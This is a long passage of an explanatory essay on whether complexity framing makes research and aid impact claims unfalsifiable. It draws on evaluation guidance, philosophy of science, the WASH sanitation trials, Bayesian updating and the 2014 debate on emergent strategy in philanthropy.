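# Does complexity framing make research impact claims unfalsifiable?

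## The charge, the reply and the terms they use

Complexity framing is the practice of describing a program's effects as emergent, nonlinear or dependent on many interacting actors, and then drawing conclusions about how anyone may judge the program. Foundations, aid agencies and research organizations all do it. For example, a funder might ask what a research group achieved with five years and a few million dollars. The director might answer that the work "shifted the field" because other researchers now ask different questions, and that nobody can trace the change to any single result because many people and events produced it together.

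That may well be true, since fields do shift, and rarely because of one paper. But if the field had stayed where it was, the director could have answered that such shifts build up slowly and then arrive all at once, so five quiet years are no cause for worry. If the field had moved the other way, the director could have said that the group might have provoked a useful reaction. An answer that fits all three outcomes is unfalsifiable, meaning that no result anyone could observe would count against it. People who fund and evaluate research disagree about whether complexity framing produces unfalsifiable claims or only claims that are hard to test.

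### The vocabulary

The usual alternative to the director's answer is a linear logic model, a diagram or table that runs in one direction from inputs (money, staff) through activities and outputs (workshops, papers) to outcomes and impact. Aid agencies often use a version called the logframe. Hertz, Brattander and Rose (2021) explain in *Complexity-Aware Monitoring and Evaluation* that planners define the activities, outputs and outcomes before the program starts, attach indicators or milestones to each, and later check whether the program met them.

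A theory of change sets out how and why people expect an activity to lead to a result, and states their assumptions. It can be linear or contain feedback loops. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British departments, prints a linear example with the assumptions written between the boxes: who will take up the program, how their behavior will change, and what benefit will follow. It also suggests writing down why each step might not happen, which is useful but rarely done.

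Complexity has no agreed definition. *Handling complexity in policy evaluation*, by Bicket, Christie and colleagues, lists eleven properties of complex systems rather than choosing a definition. Three ideas are central to this dispute.

Emergence is a pattern in a whole system that arises from interactions among its parts without any of them planning it. In *Complex, but not quite complex enough*, Mowles (2014) gives the standard example, a computer simulation of birds. Each bird matches its neighbors' speed, heads for where they are densest and keeps its distance, and a flock forms although no rule specifies one.

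Nonlinearity means that the size of an effect is not proportional to the size of its cause. Bicket and colleagues cite a six-week weight-loss program that had an impact and a three-week program with similar content that had little impact, rather than half as much.

Sensitivity to starting conditions means that a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one. One example is a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself and then by four, and repeats this with each result. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.300 leads to about 0.043, while 0.301 leads to about 0.620.

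On its own, each of these terms implies little about whether a claim can be tested. The flock is emergent but completely predictable, because the simulated birds always flock. The weight-loss result is nonlinear, and testing is how somebody found that out. The number sequence can't be predicted far ahead, but it always stays between 0 and 1, so a prediction that it would reach 2 would be wrong. Calling an outcome "emergent" therefore doesn't make claims about it untestable. Anyone who argues that it does has to say which feature of the outcome is unpredictable, and over what period.

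Mowles complains that evaluation scholars over-claim in this way, invoking "complexity science" for arguments that no particular part of the science supports. He thinks they also under-claim, because many of them sort problems into simple (following a recipe), complicated (sending a rocket to the moon) and complex (raising a child), and apply ideas about complexity only to the last kind. Mowles finds this hard to reconcile with Apollo 13, and holds that human interaction is always complex. BetterEvaluation's *Complexity*, a page on a resource site for evaluators, offers a more practical rule. It says that one program can have simple, complicated and complex aspects, and that identifying these is more useful than labeling the whole program. The director's group can count its workshops and find out whether other laboratories use its methods. Perhaps only the direction of the field is emergent,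 in which case only claims about that direction need special treatment.

Attribution means how much of a result an actor caused, whereas contribution means only that the actor was one of its causes. The director is claiming contribution, which is easier to establish than attribution but also much easier to assert without support.

### The charge

Put as an argument, the critics' case goes like this.

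1. An organization that takes money to produce an effect owes somebody evidence that the effect occurred and that the organization helped to cause it.
2. An observation can support a claim only if some other possible observation would have weakened it.
3. An organization that calls its effects emergent, nonlinear and shared among many actors can fit that description to success, to failure and to no visible change at all.
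4. So, unless the organization says something more specific, no observation weakens its claim.
5. So the claim gives a funder no reason to believe that the money did anything.

Premise 2 follows from probability theory and can be stated exactly using the likelihood ratio, the usual measure of how strongly evidence favors a claim. The argument depends mainly on the clause "unless the organization says something more specific". That clause can express three rather different complaints, and people who say "unfalsifiable" often mean one of the other two.

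One complaint is that the claim cannot be tested, which is a problem with its wording. No outcome could contradict "We shifted the field" if the sentence doesn't specify the field, the period or the direction of the shift. Rewriting it to include these details fixes the problem.

The charge can also mean that the claimant avoids saying what would count against the claim. The claim can be tested, since somebody could ask the researchers who changed topics why they changed. But the claimant never says which answer would count against it, or says so only after the answers are in. This version of the charge is about the claimant's conduct, and the relevant evidence is dated documents.

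The remaining complaint is that nobody suffers consequences when the claim fails. If the group set a clear test, failed it, published the failure and got the same grant again, its claim would still have been falsifiable, because the test showed it was false. Any fault would lie in the funding decision, and even that may be sound, since a funder who practices hits-based giving expects most grants to fail and may have good reasons to back the same people twice.

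A failed program can keep its budget even if its claims were testable, so continued funding alone doesn't show that the claims were untestable. Defenders can think of a possible test without showing that anyone meant to run it.

The people who come closest to making the charge are mostly evaluators, and they mostly complain about conduct. BetterEvaluation reports, without endorsing the view, that people sometimes dismiss complexity as a "trendy" term for avoiding accountability and planning. Delahais (2025), in *Unpacking Complexity*, a talk to Danish evaluators, asks whether complexity is "the perfect scapegoat" for failed policies and unused evaluations. He answers that people often do use it as an excuse, but that it is also why evaluators have jobs: if careful preparation guaranteed results, good design would be enough. Greg Armstrong, writing on aid management in 2010, says it is not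 news that change is complex, and that people who spend public money should still say what they hope to achieve, report later what occurred, and argue reasonably that their work contributed. He doesn't ask for attribution. RealKM's *Exploring the science of complexity* (2019), which reprints an argument for bringing complexity science into aid, also includes the warning that it has "great potential to be misappropriated and misapplied" there.

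### The reply

The defenders' argument runs as follows.

1. In a complex system, nobody knows the causes well enough beforehand to say which activity will produce which result, how much of it, or when.
2. A linear logic model obliges people to say exactly that, often with numbers.
3. So the numbers have false precision: they are more exact than the evidence behind them allows.
4. People whose funding depends on such numbers will favor work that is easy to count, and will stick to a plan after it has stopped making sense.
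5. So linear models give funders bad information and make the work worse, and funders should judge complex work in some other way.

Hertz and colleagues hold a very strong form of premise 1. They write that people may be able to explain events in complex adaptive systems afterwards but cannot predict them, or even list the possible paths in advance. For premise 4 they rely on Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency USAID, who argued that the programs that are easiest to measure are the least transformative. Barder and Ramalingam (2012) quote his term "Obsessive Measurement Disorder" in *Complexity, Adaptation, and Results*.

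The best examples are political. The Carnegie Endowment's *Improving Development Aid Design and Evaluation* (2015) imagines a foundation that funded American gay rights groups. In 2006 only Massachusetts allowed same-sex marriage, and 24 states had passed constitutional bans on gay marriage or civil unions in the previous two years. By 2014 more than half the states had legalized it in some form. A foundation that measured its results in 2006 would have seen a disaster. The report also describes reformers being punished for adapting. After the politics changed in Chile, judicial reformers had to fight their own donors for permission to use money they already held in a slightly new way. Bicket and colleagues describe British hospitals that met waiting-time targets partly by changing how they screened and reported patients, in some places without reducing the total wait much.

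The defenders' premise 4 looks right as a tendency, though a handful of anecdotes can't show how common it is. Some of the damage comes from bad indicators rather than from linearity. Armstrong discusses a complaint made at a 2010 meeting of aid professionals about having to count farmers contacted and hectares irrigated. He points out that these are completed activities, not results, and that a results report would cover harvests, nutrition and health.

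The marriage example also supports both sides. It shows that judging by one date can mislead badly, but a campaigner who said in 2006 "wait, this takes decades" would have said the same if the bans had held. Interim evidence is needed to tell the two cases apart. The Carnegie Endowment proposes checking whether a program has built broad coalitions with real political power, and whether they are growing stronger.

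If nobody can say anything beforehand about what an intervention will do, as the strong form of Premise 1 claims, then nobody has a reason to expect it to help rather than harm. That undermines the case for funding the intervention as well as the case for measuring it. A weaker premise is more defensible, namely that people can often guess the direction of an effect and some early signs of it, but not its size or date. This is enough reason to reject a table of exact targets, but it doesn't excuse the director from saying which direction and early signs to expect.

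It also matters what "some other way" means. Hertz and colleagues want funders and implementers to redefine accountability. A funder would ask whether implementers know why they acted as they did and can give a full rationale, measured against a goal that took shape along the way, rather than whether they kept to a plan. But competent people can nearly always produce a rationale afterwards, and a goal is hard to miss if they are still free to change it. The proposal does require implementers to document their changes of course, and it lets evaluators ask whether the program reached its intended trajectory. An outsider could check both if the records are dated.

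Barder and Ramalingam start from the same picture of development as a complex adaptive system but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that adaptation needs variation, a "fitness function" that tells good changes from bad ones, and selection that ends the bad ones. Without measured results, only the variation is left. They would therefore let implementers depart from the plan but hold them accountable for results. This position accepts nearly everything in the reply but does not support the director. That suggests the charge and the reply are less opposed than they sound, since linear targets can be falsely precise and "we shifted the field" can still be an empty claim.

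### What British guidance asks of evaluators

The UK government has had to turn this into instructions. Bicket and colleagues wrote them for the Centre for the Evaluation of Complexity Across the Nexus (CECAN), a research center at the University of Surrey. The Treasury published them on 1 April 2020 as a supplement to the Magenta Book (CECAN, 2020), and the 2026 edition of the main book still lists the supplement.

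Bicket and colleagues ask evaluators to map, with people who know the setting, how the program should work, and to treat that map as a "theory to be tested". Contracts should include a scoping phase and formal review points so that the evaluation design can change when the program does. Commissioners should discuss at the design stage how much quantitative certainty they will have to give up, and be ready to ask whether a quite different approach would have worked better. Evaluators should still ask causal questions. The supplement recommends experiments where they can isolate one fairly standard element in a stable context. Elsewhere, it recommends methods such as contribution analysis, which examines each link in the supposed causal chain, or simulation of what would have happened without the policy.

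In one of its examples, an evaluator compared people who received new financial resources with people who did not, and found no significant difference. Looking further, the evaluator realized that the comparison group was getting other kinds of support. The explanation "It's an interconnected system" is testable here, even though it sounds like the director's excuse, because anyone can check whether the comparison group got help.

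Other parts of the supplement are easier to abuse. Bicket and colleagues correctly warn that an evaluation that ends too early may miss a tipping point, but without a date by which the effect should appear, this warning can be used to excuse any null result. The UK Government's main guidance partly addresses this problem by requiring evaluators who use a theory-based approach to rule out alternative causes before claiming impact. The government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) adds an expectation of proportionate preregistration, which means recording the evaluation plan before the results come in.

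### Accountability and learning

Accountability means having to answer to someone for money and results, and facing consequences for the answer. An organization may answer upward to its funders, downward to the people its work affects, or internally to its own staff and mission. Ebrahim (2003) found that nongovernmental organizations emphasize accountability to donors, while downward and internal accountability are comparatively underdeveloped. This suggests a simple test for the research group. The funder could ask other researchers in the field, since they are the people the group's work affects.

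Learning means using what happened, including failures, to change later decisions. The Magenta Book gives learning and accountability as the two main reasons for evaluation and acknowledges that they can be difficult to balance. One reason is that people who lose money by reporting a failure will report fewer failures. Ebrahim (2005), in *Accountability myopia*, disputes the assumption that more accountability is always better, because accountability can become short-term rule-following. Christensen and Ebrahim (2006), in *How does accountability affect mission?*, studied a nonprofit serving immigrants and refugees and found that donors' reporting requirements did not necessarily help it achieve its mission. This is a modest finding from one organization, but it counts against the idea that a longer report form would fix the director's answer.

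A popular compromise is "accountability for learning", which RealKM's *Taking responsibility for complexity (section 3.2.6)* explains as treating an intervention as a set of hypotheses and testing how robust they are at every opportunity. This works only if a group can point to a decision it would have made differently without the learning.

Readers can sort these cases by asking four questions, as a real example shows. In 2012, the Center for International Forestry Research approached outside evaluators when its main funder was calling it useless and threatening to stop its funding, according to Delahais, one of the evaluators.

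1. *What did the organization claim?* The center claimed that twenty years of its research had contributed to sustainable forest management. It did not claim to be the only cause, and probably was not the main one.
2. *What would have counted against the claim?* The evaluators began with how forest management changes and then looked for the part that research played, so they could have found that it played none.
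3. *Who checked?* Outsiders did, though the center chose them.
4. *What followed?* This covers money, and also any decision that changed. With its main funder threatening to leave, the center at least had something to lose.

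## How a claim about a complex process can be tested

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The claim "This field will change direction some day" fails that criterion because there is no date on which anyone could declare it false. Replacing "some day" with "by 2030" would make it meet the criterion.

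Real programs are harder to refute than this suggests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that nobody can derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine took the point further in 1951. A prediction also depends on side assumptions, such as that the instruments worked and the staff followed the plan. If it fails, logic shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. If a charity predicts that latrines will make children taller, builds them, and finds the children no taller, latrines may not affect height. But families might not have used them, a flood might have fouled the wells, or the measuring boards might have been wrong. In a system with hundreds of interacting parts, a defender of the hypothesis can always blame another part.

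When a prediction fails, sometimes the fault does lie with an assumption other than the theory being tested. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, attributed the deviation to an unknown planet and calculated where that planet had to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting of Vulcan, and the discrepancy went unexplained until Einstein's theory of gravity.

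Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper, turned this into a rule in 1970. He considered a rescue acceptable, or "progressive", if it yields new predictions and some of them come true, and "degenerating" if it only explains away the last failure. By this standard, Le Verrier's Vulcan proposal was acceptable when he made it, because astronomers could look for the planet, but became a bad rescue as their searches failed to find it. Lakatos didn't set a deadline for giving up on a theory, which limits how far funders can use his rule, since they need one.

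### The sanitation trials

Three large trials of water, sanitation and hygiene (WASH) programs show how hard the rule can be to apply. Many children in poor rural areas are stunted, or far shorter than healthy children of their age. Before they had results, the SHINE Trial team (2015) set out a causal chain in *The Sanitation Hygiene Infant Nutrition Efficacy (SHINE) Trial*, in which babies swallow fecal matter where sanitation is poor, this chronically inflames the gut, and the inflammation stunts their growth. There was some evidence for this. Husseini, Darboe and colleagues (2018), in *Thresholds of socio-economic and environmental conditions necessary to escape from childhood malnutrition*, cite a study in Bangladesh in which children from clean households were 0.54 standard deviations taller for their age than children from dirty ones.

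The trials tested whether improving water, sanitation and hygiene would close such gaps. *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* (Luby, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) reports on the WASH Benefits trial in Bangladesh, which enrolled 5,551 pregnant women in 720 clusters. The researchers randomly assigned each cluster to receive either nothing or one of six packages: chlorine for drinking water, better latrines, handwashing stations, all three, nutrition (advice plus a food supplement), or all three plus nutrition. Null, Stewart and colleagues (2018) ran a companion trial in Kenya and published it under almost the same title. *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene* (Humphrey, Mbuya and colleagues, 2019) reports on the SHINE trial in Zimbabwe.

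After two years in Bangladesh, children in the nutrition group were 0.25 standard deviations taller for their age than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.36). Children who got water, latrines and handwashing together (WASH) gained 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13), which was not a detectable difference. The Zimbabwean results were similar, with gains of 0.16 from better feeding and 0.02 from WASH. The Kenyan trial also found no effect of WASH on growth. Most families had used what they received, so the researchers could not attribute the lack of effect to low use.

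Luby and colleagues wrote that either the hypothesis was flawed or their interventions had not reduced exposure to pathogens enough, which is an example of Duhem's problem. Humphrey and colleagues listed three possible explanations, the first being that their hypothesis was wrong. The others were that the interventions were too weak and that part of the damage happens before birth, since 16% of the Zimbabwean babies were already stunted at one month old.

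3ie's *The wrong fight* (2026), a post from an organization that funds impact evaluations, is much more confident. It says the null results make sense only once one understands that diet, infection, care and recontamination interact in ways "that no single-arm intervention can shift alone". But the trials also tested combined interventions. If the causes had to change together, children who got everything should have outgrown those who got only nutrition. In Bangladesh they were 0.12 shorter, though the interval (−0.26 to 0.01) just includes no difference. In Zimbabwe, the researchers found no interaction between feeding and WASH in their growth results. Anyone who still explains the null results by interaction has to say that the important causes were ones none of the packages addressed.

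Cumming, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *The implications of three major new trials*, defend a more careful version of this, arguing that in a heavily contaminated place, germs reach children by so many routes that blocking one or two may achieve nothing. The World Health Organization and the Gates Foundation convened this group of experts, which includes several of the trialists.

The claim that the interventions were too weak can be checked, because it implies that the homes stayed dirty. The Kenyan and Bangladeshi trials also measured *E. coli* in the households. In Kenya, chlorination reduced it in stored drinking water, but no package reduced it on children's hands. Four months into the Bangladesh trial, the combined WASH package had cut contamination of stored water by 62% but had no detectable effect on contamination of soil, hands, flies or food. Later rounds of measurement found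 somewhat cleaner food. So the claim passed a test that it could have failed, and Lakatos would have counted this in its favor.

The claim that a stronger program *would* make children taller is harder to test. Cumming and colleagues support a call for "transformative WASH", which they admit is "not clearly defined, nor as yet evaluated". Without a definition, nobody can show that it doesn't work, because its supporters can always say that a failed program was not transformative enough.

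Some suspected that the earlier trials had treated too few households, since the Bangladesh packages reached only about a tenth of the people in each village. *Effects of a community-driven water, sanitation, and hygiene intervention* (Quattrochi, Croke and colleagues, 2025) tested a national program in the Democratic Republic of Congo that worked with whole villages. More than three years later, households in those villages were 24 percentage points more likely to report using an improved water source and 18 points more likely to report an improved toilet, but their children were no taller and had no less diarrhea. However, water from the improved sources was often filthy, and the water stored in people's homes was no cleaner than in the control villages, so the lack of health benefits could again be explained by saying the program had not done enough. Quattrochi and colleagues explained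 it that way and called for more ambitious programs. They also cite a pooled analysis of 11 trials in which the average effect on growth was 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04), and suggest that other differences between households may explain the older correlations.

WASH may also have helped some groups of children without the benefit showing in the average. Hemlock, Kwong and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to identify subgroups with the highest expected benefit*, searched the Bangladesh data for such groups and found none for growth or diarrhea. However, Humphrey and colleagues mention a trial in Mali in which a community-led sanitation campaign made children taller.

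The CRADLE trial, also in Bangladesh, shows a better way to rescue a claim. According to its protocol, *Effects of household concrete floors on maternal and child health*, the researchers suspect that children pick up infections from soil floors, so they are replacing the floors with concrete in half of 800 homes. The main outcome is worm infection, but the trial's *study design* page also lists growth. The researchers have therefore named in advance a route of infection, a remedy and the outcomes they will measure. The growth claim for transformative WASH looks degenerating until its supporters do the same, by stating how far contamination has to fall and how much taller the children should then be.

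### How much a result should change anyone's mind

Popper and Lakatos sort theories into good and bad, but most evidence only makes a claim somewhat more or less likely. Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Call the claim H and the evidence E:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. P(E|H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true.

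Suppose a research director says that the group's work "shifted the field", and a funder starts out 30% confident that the work mattered. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The director then reports that the field has seen "a lot of new energy". If that report is equally likely whether or not the work mattered, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the funder should still be 30% confident, even if the report is accurate.

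Suppose instead that the director had named a sign in advance, for example that two outside laboratories would adopt the group's method within three years. If the probability of this is 0.40 if the work mattered and 0.05 if it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 8. If the sign appears, the odds rise to about 3.43 and the funder's confidence to about 77%. If it doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and confidence falls to about 21%.

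That drop is small, as defenders of complex work rightly insist. Useful research often leaves no early sign, so a missing sign is weak evidence of failure, but it is still evidence. The funder expects to see the sign with probability 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.155. Weighting the funder's confidence after each possible result by the probability of that result gives 0.155 × 0.774 + 0.845 × 0.213 = 0.30, which is the confidence the funder started with. Whenever seeing something would raise a person's confidence, not seeing it has to lower it, so a director who counts an early sign as evidence of success has to count its absence as some evidence of failure.

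The test is much weaker if the director doesn't name the sign beforehand. Suppose there are ten possible signs, independent of each other and each with the probabilities above, and the director reports only that at least one appeared. The probability of that is 0.99 if the work mattered and 0.40 if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.5 and confidence rises only to about 52%. With thirty possible signs, confidence rises only to about 35%. Hemlock and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance, but even their one positive finding needs care. They tested 18 combinations of package and outcome for differences between households and found one, in how much improved latrines helped child development, which is about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

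A few research groups put predictions on record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, did so in connection with Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of its research.

The formula also explains why the sanitation trials settled less than people hoped. A null result on height is likely if the hypothesis is false, but also if it is true and the interventions were weak, so it does little to distinguish between these possibilities. The *E. coli* measurements were cheaper and did more to distinguish between them.

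### Looking for traces

Nobody can randomize the history of a research field, but process tracing is a method for studying single cases like this. The investigator reconstructs the sequence of events and looks for evidence that would exist if one explanation were true but not if its rivals were. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test, each of which can be expressed as a pair of probabilities. The figures below are invented and again start from 30%.

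| Test | Probability of the evidence if the work mattered | Probability if it didn't | Confidence if the evidence appears | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 34% | 26% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 0.40 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 89% | 2% |

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if a claim is true. If the director's group changed other researchers' minds, those researchers should have heard of its work before they switched topics. Finding that they had heard of it adds little support, since people in a field usually know of each other, but finding that they had not nearly rules out the claim.

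A smoking-gun test works the other way round. A dated grant proposal in which an outside laboratory gives the group's result as its reason for switching would be strong evidence, but its absence would mean little, because most people never write down why they changed their minds. An organization that looks only for smoking guns puts its claim at little risk, so a fair evaluation also needs hoop tests.

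3ie defends methods like this as rigorous and says that Bayesian updating makes them less subjective. It has used them, with stated confidence levels and an independent jury, to validate 146 cases of research influencing policy, from 81 projects. This is much better than a collection of success stories. The arithmetic is easy, but people still have to choose the probabilities, and the benefit comes mostly from writing them down where a jury can dispute them. The post gives only the number of claims that passed, and it would help to know how many the jury rejected.

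### Can "we contributed" fail?

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis around 2000 for programs without a control group. The evaluator writes down a theory of change and its risks, collects existing evidence, drafts a "contribution story", looks for its weak points, and gathers more evidence on them. Mayne thought it reasonable to conclude that a program contributed to an outcome if the theory was plausible, the activities took place, the expected steps followed, and the evaluator had examined the other likely causes.

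Most of these requirements are hoop tests. If an evaluator checks four links, each with the hoop probabilities in the table, passing all four raises confidence from 30% to about 73%, but only if the tests are independent, which they seldom are. If the field was moving the director's way for other reasons, people would come to the workshops, cite the papers and adopt the vocabulary anyway. That one rival explanation would account for all four passes, which together would then be little more evidence than a single pass. The strength of the case therefore depends mostly on how well the evaluator examines other causes, which is the easiest step to do badly.

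Whether the claim "we contributed" can be shown to be false depends on what it means. If it means "we were among the people involved", it is trivially true of any group that took part. It could also mean that without the group the change would have come later, been smaller or been less likely. That claim could fail because the group's work came after the change, the people who changed course never encountered the work, or a similar field shifted just as fast without such a group. The evaluators of the Center for International Forestry Research tested its claim in a way that allowed for this kind of failure.

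Even the stronger claim does not include an estimate of how large the contribution was. A funder choosing between two groups that both contributed needs at least a rough idea of how much each contributed.

### Multiplying along a chain

The complaint about false precision applies to rough estimates of size. *How can we evaluate complex interventions?* (Masset, 2022) describes Educate!, a program that teaches job skills in Ugandan secondary schools. A school has to agree to take part, the materials have to arrive, students have to learn the skills, employers have to want them, and the student has to find a job. If an analyst gives each of these five steps a probability of 0.5, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%.

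If the analyst isn't sure that each figure is 0.5, though, and would accept anything from 0.3 to 0.7, then the answer lies between 0.3⁵ and 0.7⁵. That is a range of 0.24% to 16.8%, and the top is about 69 times the bottom. Anyone who gives "3.1%" in a proposal without the range is claiming knowledge that nobody has.

The full range is a little unfair to the analyst, because the product reaches either end only if every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and every value between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely, the product will usually fall between about 1% and 6%. But an analyst who is too optimistic about one guess tends to be too optimistic about the others, so the wide range is still plausible.

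Multiplying is also correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier links having held. The analyst should ask how likely students are to learn the skills *in schools that joined and got the materials*, which may differ from how likely students are to learn them in general. Suppose half of all districts are well run, and each link holds with probability 0.9 in those and 0.1 in the others. Each link then holds half the time overall, and multiplying these overall probabilities gives 3.1% again. The true figure is 29.5%, because the links tend to succeed or fail together. Ignoring the conditions can also make the estimate too high, for example if the schools that are easiest to recruit are the least able to teach.

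The defenders are right about the single number, but an analyst can still estimate a range. If its assumptions are stated, a range shows how uncertain the estimate is and can still guide a decision. If the program would be worth its cost at a 0.1% chance of success, the whole range is above that threshold and the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the program needs a 5% chance, the range falls on both sides of the threshold, and the analyst should say so and find out which link to study. CEDIL's *Evaluating complex interventions* (2022), a brief from a British-funded center for research on development evaluation, recommends "mechanism experiments" for this. Its example is the idea that police patrols against illegal guns might reduce obesity by reducing crime and therefore stress. If researchers already know that patrols reduce crime and that less crime means less stress, they need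 only test whether less stress reduces obesity.

Ranges address only part of the complaint. They can't include a link that nobody thought of, or a benefit that arrives by another route, such as teachers using the new methods with students outside the program. A single wide range is also hard to prove wrong, although a funder with many projects that are each unlikely to succeed can check whether they succeed about as often as the estimates imply.

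### Trials on complex systems

Some defenders go further and say that randomized trials are the wrong tool for any complex system. The economist Matt Collin answered them in 2013 in Aid Thoughts' *An apple a day means nothing in a complex system*. He pointed out that the human body is a complex system full of feedback loops and unknown quantities, and doctors still rely on trials. Medical trials have limits familiar to people in aid. They are good at measuring average effects over a short period, but bad at measuring long-term effects or how several treatments interact. Doctors don't treat these limits as a reason to abandon trials and rely on their memory of which patients died.

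Collin's commenters mostly attacked the analogy. Søren replied that cells are not social and political actors, and that a trial needs a fairly stable system in which the average at one moment is worth knowing. If the system keeps changing, Søren argued, how it changes matters more. Kartik argued that results from more complex settings are less likely to apply elsewhere, and that trials are useful mostly because their results do apply elsewhere. Collin conceded that trials reveal little about how institutions change. He claimed only that complexity by itself is no reason to reject them.

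Collin is right about that, and the sanitation trials support him, since researchers got a clear answer about specific packages in three very messy settings. But Kartik's worry is serious too, and Luby and colleagues give an example of it. In a slightly earlier trial in nearby communities, the identical chlorine intervention had cut reported diarrhea by 36%. In WASH Benefits it had no clear effect, probably because diarrhea was much less common, affecting about 6% of control children in a given week compared with 11% in the earlier trial. Adam Cernea Clark, another commenter, pointed out that when a treatment works in one place and fails in another, researchers learn where to look for the difference. Here the difference suggests that chlorine should do more where diarrhea is common, which researchers can test.

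Masset is more critical of trials than Collin, and more specific than the commenters. He thinks trials suit programs with long causal chains, like Educate!, particularly when researchers also study how staff carried out the program. Trials can handle packages of several components, but only at very high cost. He recommends evaluating a portfolio of projects across a whole country by comparing that country with a weighted blend of similar ones, a method economists used to estimate the effect of reunification on German output. CEDIL considers simulation the only option for evaluating attempts to change an entire health or market system.

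Simulation is the weakest of these, as CEDIL acknowledges. In Afghanistan, a trial of performance bonuses for health workers had found no impact. Researchers then modelled the system with its feedback loops, tried different bonus schemes in the model, and concluded that bonuses would probably improve care if they matched each worker's contribution. Unlike most excuses for a null result, the model produced a new prediction. Lakatos would also ask whether that prediction came true, and it remains a conjecture until someone pays bonuses that way and measures the care. CEDIL says in general terms that researchers must check such models against field data.

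Masset also warns against "complexification", by which he means managers and researchers claiming that a program is too complex to evaluate. He would rather they tried whichever rigorous method is available before falling back on desk reviews and interviews. But this advice is not enough for system-level programs, which he describes as too big to have a theory of change, with activities that staff work out as they go. Whatever the method, an evaluator of such a program has no prediction to test unless someone makes its managers write one down each time they change course.

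### What complexity science does predict

Mowles supports his charge of over-claiming with examples from his own field. One evaluator drew on complexity science to conclude that all groups produce a hierarchy of roles and that evaluators should be inclusive and share information. Another held that it helps to reduce uncertainty. Mowles says it is difficult to trace how they got from their sources to these conclusions.

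In a 2022 post for the European Evaluation Society, Jonny Morell says he thinks evaluators mostly use complexity as a metaphor. He compares this to announcing "I will analyze my data with statistics", which is meaningful but doesn't specify what the speaker will do. He wants evaluators to name the particular behavior they expect, such as sensitivity to starting conditions, and to choose their measurements accordingly. He thinks familiar methods are enough for most of this work.

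Naming the behavior helps because models of complex systems do yield predictions, usually about patterns. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). With 2.5 in place of 4, almost any starting number between 0 and 1 leads to a sequence that settles at 0.6. With 3.2, the sequence eventually alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. With 4, it never settles, but from almost every starting point it spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, so a forecast that it would spend half its time near 0.5 would be wrong.

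Mowles describes how certain liquids suddenly start to flow in an organized pattern when the heat reaches a critical level, and CEDIL notes that simulations of interacting people can predict tipping points. So when the director says that a field will "tip", it is fair to ask roughly how many laboratories have to adopt the method first, and what adoption should look like before and after the tipping point.

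Mowles would warn against relying too heavily on this. The simulated birds never do more than flock, because they are identical and follow the same rules. When modelers make the individuals differ, they get patterns that the programmers could not have foreseen, and people are at least that varied. He also stresses that a pattern in the whole may reveal very little about the local events that produced it. This is a problem for critics who want to trace an outcome directly to a grant, but it is a bigger problem for the director, because even a correct forecast that the field would shift wouldn't show that the group had shifted it. To show that, the director would still need something like the other laboratory's dated proposal.

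## The 2014 dispute over emergent strategy in foundations

In the 2000s, many foundations took up "strategic philanthropy", which means setting clear goals, stating how grants should achieve them and measuring the results. Mark Kramer helped spread the idea, first in a 1999 article with the business scholar Michael Porter and later through FSG, a consulting firm he co-founded. In 2014, Kramer, John Kania and Patty Russell wrote that the approach was often disappointing. *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World* appeared in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which also published replies from scholars and foundation staff.

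They divide problems into simple (building a hospital), complicated (developing a vaccine) and complex (improving a population's health), the scheme that Mowles questions. They argue that logic models suit the first two kinds because people can repeat what worked. A population's health depends on incomes, diet, social norms and other factors that keep influencing each other, so a program that succeeded once may not succeed again. They say a foundation that takes on such a problem should keep a clear "strategic intent" but accept that it cannot predict specific outcomes. They call this emergent strategy, a term from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. The board still sets goals and budgets but stops expecting staff to follow a detailed multi-year plan.

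If a foundation states an intent but predicts no outcomes, almost any result is consistent with that intent. Whether anyone can test an emergent strategy therefore depends on the practices used with it, and the article recommends three.

### How each practice could fail

*Co-creating strategy* means planning with the other organizations whose behavior will affect the outcome. The article's main example is the Rockefeller Foundation's work on impact investing, which seeks a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. In 2007, Rockefeller brought leading investors to its conference center in Bellagio, Italy, where they coined the term "impact investing". A second meeting in 2008 produced a shared framework. Kania, Kramer and Russell say this process also influenced the partners' own strategies. That claim would be false if the partners' plans had not changed. Co-creation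 would also have failed if the people it was meant to help had little say.

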